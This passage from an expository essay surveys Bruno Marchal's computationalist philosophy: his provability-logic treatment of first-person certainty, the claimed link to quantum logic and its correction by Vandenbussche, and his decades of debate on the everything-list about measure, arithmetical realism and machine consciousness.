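| □p∧◇p∧p | Sensing p | X and X* | X1 and X1* |

G* proves that all three are equivalent to □p, because whatever a sound machine can prove is also true and consistent. But G does not prove these equivalences, so the machine has to treat the variants as different in its own reasoning, and they obey different laws. Marchal takes this to be the source of the difference between the first-person and third-person points of view. Several logicians, including George Boolos and Robert Goldblatt, had independently found the laws for □p∧p.

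The case for defining certainty as □p∧◇p comes from the duplicated traveller. Here □p means that p holds in all his continuations, and ◇p means that it holds in at least one. If □p were enough for certainty, a traveller with no continuations would be certain both that he will see Moscow and that he won't, because □p would hold for every p. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine cannot rule out such dead ends, so the definition must exclude them by adding ◇p. The new operator then obeys D, the axiom Marchal had used with Smets.

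Marchal interprets the truths that belong to Z1* but not Z1, or to X1* but not X1, as a place for sensations, which people have but cannot fully communicate. This is the weakest step in the programme, because a machine may fail to prove many things without feeling any of them, and the logic gives no reason to think that it feels these particular ones.

### A sign of quantum logic

Marchal then restricts p to Σ1 sentences, which have the form "there is a number *n* such that P(*n*)", where a machine can check P(*n*) for any given *n*. "This program stops" is an example, because a machine can run the program for *n* steps and check whether it has stopped. If such a sentence is true, trying each number in turn will eventually find one that works, so the machine can prove the sentence, and p→□p holds. He uses this restriction to bring in the universal dovetailer, which reaches a state only if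 some finite computation leads to it.

With this restriction, Z1* contains the formula p→□◇p, where the box and diamond are now those of observation. To keep the two meanings apart, write ■p for □p∧◇p, and ◆p for ¬■¬p, which works out as "□p or ◇p". The formula is then p→■◆p. Suppose p is a true Σ1 sentence:

1. The machine proves p, and it can prove that it does, so □□p holds.
2. It can therefore prove the weaker claim "□p or ◇p", so □◆p holds.
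3. A consistent machine cannot refute what it proves, so ◇◆p holds too. Together these give ■◆p.

The third step needs the machine's consistency, so the formula is in Z1* but not in Z1.

The formula interests Marchal because of quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann introduced in 1936. In quantum logic, "A and (B or C)" need not be equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". In 1974 Goldblatt showed how to translate a minimal version of it into a modal logic called B, whose axioms are K, □p→p and p→□◇p. The last axiom expresses symmetry between states, so that if one state is accessible from another, the second is also accessible from the first. Quantum states have this symmetry, since if a measurement could find one state in place of another, the reverse is also possible.

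It is interesting that the formula came out, because Marchal did not put quantum mechanics into his definitions. But deriving it takes only three short steps about provability, so it is only slight evidence about physics. Z1* is also not the same logic as B. It lacks necessitation and even the rule that leads from p→q to □p→□q, so Goldblatt's translation does not carry over directly. Marchal concedes in the memoir that this makes the "miracle" somewhat relative.

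The memoir also leaves open whether these logics violate Bell's inequalities, which limit how strongly the results of distant measurements can agree if each particle carries its properties with it and nothing travels between the particles. Real particles exceed these limits, so a correct logic of observation must allow violations. The logics also deal only with certainty, so they do not yet give the traveller's probability of 1/2, let alone the odds of seeing a flying pig.

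In 2004 Marchal said he did not know whether it was good or bad news for comp that he had found several different quantum logics. At the 2015 seminar he said that the machine's logic of the observable and the logic of actual observation fit "very well together", and in 2017 he wrote that observation had partially confirmed the theory. Neither text mentions a result on Bell's inequalities, and the abstract of the 2015 article still refers to "a series of open problems", so his caution in 2004 seems more justified.

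### Vandenbussche's correction

Marchal at first overlooked one of these quantum logics, S4Grz1, because he thought the logic of knowing would collapse into ordinary logic if p was a Σ1 sentence. Since p→□p holds for such sentences, □p∧p is equivalent to p, and the box seems to have no effect.

Éric Vandenbussche found the error. The equivalence holds for Σ1 sentences, but the negation of a Σ1 sentence need not be Σ1. For example, "This program never stops" can be true even if the machine cannot prove it. One therefore cannot substitute ¬p for p, and the box still matters in compound formulas.

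Marchal admitted in a note to the 2004 talk that he had "missed badly" the logic S4Grz1. The memoir keeps the wrong sentence and corrects it in a footnote that thanks Vandenbussche. The correction helped Marchal, because S4Grz1 contains p→□◇p and, unlike Z1*, keeps necessitation. But the Lille jury had apparently not noticed the mistake.

Vandenbussche also solved the first open problem in the thesis. This was probably finding a complete set of axioms for the Z logics, since he wrote an unpublished manuscript on that subject in 2005. In a message announcing the article *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics*, Marchal (2015) said that the article explained the solution for the first time.

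### Plotinus, seminars and a Saturday course

In the Siena paper, Marchal related his logics to Plotinus, the third-century philosopher who held that everything comes from the One through Intellect and Soul, with matter at the lowest level. In his later summary, included by Adamatzky and colleagues, arithmetical truth corresponds to the One, G* (restricted to Σ1 sentences) to Intellect, S4Grz1 to Soul, and Z1* and X1* to two kinds of matter. The Plotinian names add no theorems, and the claim in the Siena paper's title that the theory is falsifiable rests on the same comparison with quantum logic as before.

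There are few records of Marchal's later teaching. His home page has a picture of a blackboard from a "Saturday Course" on 2 June 2007, but doesn't give the subject or audience. His 2014 talk on the UDA at IRIDIA is on YouTube. In April 2015 he gave two more seminars there, one on self-reproduction and, six days later, one on translating the UDA into arithmetic. He also gave lessons by email.

### Reception, and his present position

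In the memoir, Marchal writes that numerous people have independently verified the reversal, but he does not name them, and there is little sign of them in print. His publication list has four pieces by others: Delahaye's column, the notice of the *Le Monde* prize, Vandenbussche's manuscript, and a 2003 article by Giuseppe Melillo in a magazine of the Swiss technical university EPFL. Delahaye questioned an assumption, but he was Marchal's supervisor. No published criticism of the 2013 or 2015 article by an outside logician or philosopher has been found.

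Marchal did find colleagues among theoretical biologists. *Stepping Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm in Biology* (Simeonov, Brezina and Cottam, 2011) lists him among 17 contributors to the white paper of INBIOSA, an EU-funded project to develop a new mathematics for living things. *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology* ran special issues on this approach in 2013, 2015 and 2017, the same years it published Marchal. These biologists were open to his work more than they agreed with it, since a note in the white paper's margin states that "Organisms are not machines". Publishing there may also help explain the lack of criticism, because few readers of a biophysics journal could check a proof in provability logic.

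The 2017 article, the latest dated evidence of Marchal's position, gives his affiliation as IRIDIA. He would now be about 71, so he may well have retired.

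## Two decades of posts on the everything-list

Marchal met most of his critics by email. In January 1998 the programmer Wei Dai founded the everything-list, a public mailing list. In *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) invited people to discuss "the idea that all possible universes exist" and suggested papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. Later that year Dai proposed b-money, a form of digital cash that the bitcoin white paper cites, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

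Marchal's earliest known message, *RE* (1999), dates from 14 January 1999, seven months after the Lille defence. Signing himself "Bruno", he compared his work with Tegmark's and asked for patience while he prepared an English version. His latest known message is from 19 December 2020. He may have posted before or after these dates, and no archive gives a count of his messages. In January 2026 the *Everything List* on Google Groups showed 5,812 conversations across all members, and Marchal's name did not appear in the latest 30.

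The messages are dated and appear alongside their replies, so they are a good record of what Marchal thought at the time and which objections he met. But they are weak evidence that specialists accept his argument, because anyone could subscribe, there were no referees, and a member who stopped replying may have been persuaded or may have lost interest or been busy.

### The argument in fifteen steps

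On 31 January 2000, Marchal set out the whole argument in 15 steps in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (Marchal, 2000). He called it a proof, meaning an argument that should either convince readers or lead them to find an error. Readers who thought the reversal absurd could treat the argument as a refutation of comp, as list member Gilles Henri did.

The post separates its assumptions unusually clearly. Marchal writes comp as ∃*n* SURV-SUBST(*n*) + CT + AR, for survival at some level of replacement *n*, Church's thesis and arithmetical realism. He also assumes a little everyday psychology, enough to understand what accepting an artificial brain would mean. He then adds five temporary assumptions and promises to remove them:

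| Assumption | Content | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| NEURO | Copying the brain in the skull, at about the level of molecules, is enough | Step 13 works without it |
| CU | A concrete universe exists | Step 15 removes it |
| CUD | A universal dovetailer is running in that universe | Step 15 removes it |
| 3-locality | Distant computations do not disturb each other | Marchal does not say where he drops it |
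| Occam's razor | One should not assume more than an explanation needs | The movie graph argument can replace it |

Under the locality assumption, distant events can change what a teleported traveller expects to see, even though they cannot affect whether he survives. Suppose he teleports from the centre of the galaxy to its edge. A star exploding at the opposite edge makes no difference to his survival. But if a machine there builds a second copy of him, he can no longer be sure which edge he will see. Marchal compares this "non-locality" with quantum mechanics.

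The 2004 version has only eight steps. The seventh reaches the running dovetailer, and the eighth is the movie graph argument, which in 2000 was an alternative to Occam's razor. By 2007 Marchal had also stopped listing arithmetical realism as a separate assumption, explaining in *Re* (2007) that Church's thesis already includes it. A reader who doubts arithmetical realism still has the same reason to reject comp.

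### Nine copies in Moscow

After the "QED" in the 2000 post, Marchal replied to a correspondent, "RS", almost certainly the list member Russell Standish, who had not understood a remark about probability. Marchal described an "apparent objective weakness" in his reasoning. He said he had never tried to hide it, but had come to think that stressing it too early was bad teaching.

He imagines that a machine in Brussels scans and destroys him, and that computers then run ten copies of him in simulated surroundings. One copy finds itself in Washington and nine in Moscow. The nine Moscow simulations are identical, so those nine copies have the same experience. He asks what probability he should give to finding himself in Moscow.

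Counting copies gives a 9/10 probability of Moscow. But Marchal had argued that delays and simulations make no difference because the traveller cannot notice them, and by the same reasoning nine identical experiences should count as one. That leaves two distinguishable outcomes, Washington and Moscow, each with a probability of 1/2, even with a million copies in Moscow.

This second rule fails badly when a dovetailer is running. A brain with *n* on-off inputs has 2ⁿ possible next combinations of them, and the dovetailer supplies them all. Even a tiny eye with 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible next images. If all are equally likely, the person should expect to see static at every moment, because patterns of random dots vastly outnumber images of things like a falling pencil. Nobody sees constant static, so Marchal concluded that either comp or the rule is false.

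Going back to counting copies doesn't help much, because a dovetailer that never stops makes infinitely many copies in both cities, and there is no obvious way to get 9/10 from two infinite counts.

As a remedy, Marchal proposed weighing whole computational histories instead of single states, with every step of a history included. Some histories stop and others run forever. He argued that one can ignore those that stop, because they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas the endless ones are at least as numerous as the real numbers. He called this "immortality with a revenge". But the larger set need not have all the weight. If the first history that stops has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, their weights add up to 1, which leaves none for the endless ones.

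He also considered Schmidhuber's answer, the universal prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit of its length. The short programs this favours tend to produce orderly worlds, so the prior could explain why pencils fall. Marchal thought it worked directly only if a person's "brain", meaning everything that needs copying, was the entire universe. Otherwise one has to combine the programs' weights with the person's present state and possible futures. He wrote "::" for the missing operation and admitted he had never been able to define it. Forgetting made the problem harder, because two different histories can merge if the person no longer remembers what distinguished them.

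This is why he turned to provability logic, which lets him ask what holds in every continuation without first deciding how much weight to give each one. That makes the problem easier to handle, but it does not settle the choice between 9/10 and 1/2.

### Schmidhuber and the real numbers

A year later Schmidhuber objected to Marchal's claim that a dovetailer generates all the real numbers, calling it nonsense. The real numbers are uncountable, meaning that no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can include them all. The dovetailer's steps and outputs are countable, so it cannot generate them all.

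In *Re*, Marchal (2001) answered on 27 January with a simpler program. It first prints 0.0 and 0.1, then 0.00, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.11, and then all eight strings with three binary digits. Round *k* prints 2ᵏ strings of length *k*, so after *k* rounds the program has printed 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 strings, a finite number. Yet for any real number between 0 and 1, it eventually prints the opening digits to any desired length. One third, for example, is 0.010101… in binary, and the program prints 0.0, 0.01, 0.010 and so on, but never the whole expansion.

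This is all Marchal meant by "generate". He agreed that the dovetailer does not list the reals, and conceded that the word might be a bad choice. The strings form a tree that forks at every digit. The program reaches each fork at some step, so there are countably many forks, and these are what Schmidhuber was counting. Marchal was counting the endless paths through the tree, of which there are uncountably many.

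Marchal insisted on the paths because, if delays make no difference, no finite stage of the dovetailer's run is special, so all the infinite histories through the state have to count.

Schmidhuber was right about the program's output, and Marchal was right to distinguish it from the endless paths. But the dispute matters less than it seems for working out probabilities, because if each fork's weight equals the total weight of its two branches, those weights determine the probabilities for the endless paths. Choosing the weights is the hard part. Splitting the weight equally at every fork produces white noise, and Marchal said he was still "a billion miles" from isolating the right measure, if it exists.

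List members used "white rabbits" for absurd events, such as a pencil turning into a flying pig. Marchal hoped that quantum mechanics would help explain why people don't see them. He suggested that white rabbits might be extremely numerous but cancel each other out, as waves do. Ordinary probabilities cannot cancel because they are never negative, so he would first have to derive something like quantum amplitudes from the theory of machines. He had not done so.

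The subject came up again on a sister list, Fabric of Alternate Reality. Prince (2015), in *Schmidhuber's time*, doubted that a dovetailer could finish even one program for a universe with infinitely many branches. Marchal gave his usual answer about delays and still held that, at least at first sight, there were uncountably many "dreams".

### Is there a measure problem?

*What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (Nelson, October 2007) discussed another way to assign probabilities. "UD" here seems to mean the universal distribution, also called the universal prior, not the dovetailer. "ASSA" is the absolute self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers or moments of experience. Marchal preferred a relative version, in which people start from their present state and ask what comes next.

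Dai asked why there was a problem at all. If everything exists, then people in lawful universes exist, and they have no more reason to be surprised than a lottery winner has.

Nelson answered that somebody who won the lottery every day would look for an explanation. He described three kinds of universe that fit everything people had seen so far. In the first, the laws of physics would change on 1 November 2007. In the second, they would stay the same. The third was a uniform gas in which a chance fluctuation looked like an orderly world. Nelson asked what justifies betting on the second, as everyone does.

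Dai replied by giving up the odds. He regarded himself as living in all three universes, but cared much less about the first and third because they were too arbitrary, so he would act as if he lived only in the second. Nelson asked whether this was just probability under another name. Dai said it was almost the same, but gave better results in a few cases.

Marchal thought the absolute assumption failed earlier, because nobody had said which observers belong in the draw. If bacteria count, one should expect to be a bacterium. Under comp, he said, the set is perfectly clear: {Washington, Moscow} for the duplicated traveller, and all the computations through the person's present state for someone facing a dovetailer. He argued that Dai could disagree only by rejecting one of the first seven steps of the UDA, and asked which one. Dai's next two messages in the thread were replies to Nelson.

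Marchal's criticism is good, but knowing which outcomes to consider does not determine their probabilities. In his example of the ten copies, everyone agrees that the outcomes are Washington and Moscow, but the probability of Moscow is still in doubt.

### The last step

Other members objected to the movie graph argument and to the idea that computations need no physical computer. In 1999 Jacques Mallah, then a graduate student, was working on a rule for when a physical object carries out a computation. Such a rule might have answered the argument by not counting a replayed film as a computation, but Mallah conceded that his proposal needed modification (Mallah 1999, *Re*). Marchal took the criticism in good humour, and that October he repeated Mallah's name for the argument, the "crackpot proof" (Bruno 1999, *Re*).

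In the 2015 thread, Prince and a member called LizR both had trouble with the last step. Stathis Papaioannou remarked that most people who accept such arguments give up computationalism, as Maudlin did. Prince objected that anyone who assumes a realm of mathematical objects can say that people already live there, without needing a dovetailer. He wanted a good argument that the realm exists.

Marchal regards arithmetical realism as a very modest assumption. Later in 2015 he wrote that parents accept it if they don't take their children out of school when they're taught that there are infinitely many primes. But his critics can also accept that there are infinitely many primes without accepting that computations in arithmetic have experiences.

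John Clark, one of the list's most persistent members, wrote in 2020 that "you need matter to explain numbers". Marchal had replied to Clark the year before, in a thread that Thrift (2019) started with *Computational self-reference and the universal algorithm*. He asked how the physical universe, if it makes computations real, selects one person's consciousness from all the equivalent computations in arithmetic. He thought that merely saying it does was no more informative than saying that God did it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that computations in arithmetic already have experiences, but Clark can avoid it by denying that they do, since the universe would then have nothing to select.

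### Lessons by email

Marchal also used the lists to teach. Marchal (2006) recommended a step-by-step exchange with Joel Dobrzelewski, begun on 28 June 2001, as the simplest version of the UDA. When Youness Ayaita, a newcomer, asked for a short outline in 2007, Marchal gave one reluctantly. He preferred people to reach the conclusion themselves, because those who heard only the result might decide he belonged in an asylum.

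In 2018 he taught combinators, a programming language with only two basic symbols, K and S. Their rules are:

- K*xy* = *x*
- S*xyz* = *xz*(*yz*)

The first exercise is to build a program I that returns its input. SKK works, because SKK*x* = K*x*(K*x*) = *x*. A harder one is to build a program M that applies its input to itself, so that M*x* = *xx*. One pupil tentatively suggested SII, which is correct because SII*x* = I*x*(I*x*) = *xx*. Marchal then asked what happens when M is applied to itself. MM becomes MM again, so the program never stops. This is the symbolic amoeba that he had found in *Gödel's Proof* as a schoolboy.

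In June 2019 he mentioned in Thrift's thread that he had spent a day on oral exams and that his students had asked for some set theory, so he was still teaching at about 64.

He was still answering questions in December 2020, in a thread that Mindey I. (2020) started with *A universe where everything exists?* Telmo Menezes asked whether a machine could get from G, what it can prove about itself, to G*, what is true about it. Marchal explained that one can take Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of whole numbers, and add the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The new theory proves the consistency of the old one but not its own, so one can add that statement too, and so on. A machine can thus keep learning truths of this kind without ever reaching the end. One can also write a theory that asserts its own consistency, but by Gödel's second theorem that theory is inconsistent.

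Marchal also found his translators through the lists. Russell Standish, whose question had prompted the account of the ten copies, translated the memoir into English with Kim Jones. Jones posted on the sister list in 2015 and sided strongly with Marchal. When Francom (2015), in *Hi Bruno, regarding matters of Soul*, asked Marchal what souls had to do with physics, Jones answered first and said that the only alternative to arithmetical realism was belief in "magical stuff" like matter.

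### Conscious machines

Marchal answered Francom that every sound universal machine has a soul, and that the soul is not a machine. He presented this as a theorem, which depends on defining the soul as the knower described by □p∧p, "provable and true". A machine cannot define its own knower, because it cannot define truth for its own language. Gary Oberbrunner replied that everything depended on the definition. He suspected that Marchal's had nothing to do with eternal life or salvation, so some people might think "soul" the wrong word. Marchal said he meant the subject of first-person experience. But the theorem does not show that the machine has any experience, and his account of sensations has the same gap.

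Marchal went further in Mindey I.'s thread, writing on 13 December 2020 that a universal machine with no program in it is "already maximally (somehow) conscious", though its consciousness is dissociated and outside time and space. Menezes objected that consciousness seems to be all or nothing. Marchal agreed five days later and suggested "maximally awake" instead, meaning a state with no false beliefs. He thought babies are born in this state and soon forget it.

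In one of his last known posts, on 19 December, Marchal likened the theory called Robinson arithmetic to a lower animal and Peano arithmetic to a higher one. Robinson arithmetic has rules for adding and multiplying, which are enough to make it universal. Peano arithmetic adds induction, the principle that any property that holds for 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds for every number. He likened it to a higher animal because induction allows it to prove that it is universal and to prove some of its own limits.

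Other members of the thread brought up artificial intelligence. Clark wanted to start from intelligent behaviour, as in the Turing test. Brent Meeker proposed an "engineering solution" of building AI systems that act intelligently, explain their conscious thoughts, and can be adjusted to be more humorous or less pessimistic. Meeker thought that once people could do this, they would understand all there is to understand about consciousness.

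Marchal holds that a computer is conscious before anyone programs it, and that better AI would therefore not settle whether machines can be conscious. An unprogrammed computer does nothing that could confirm this, so the claim depends entirely on his arguments for comp and for his definition of the knower.
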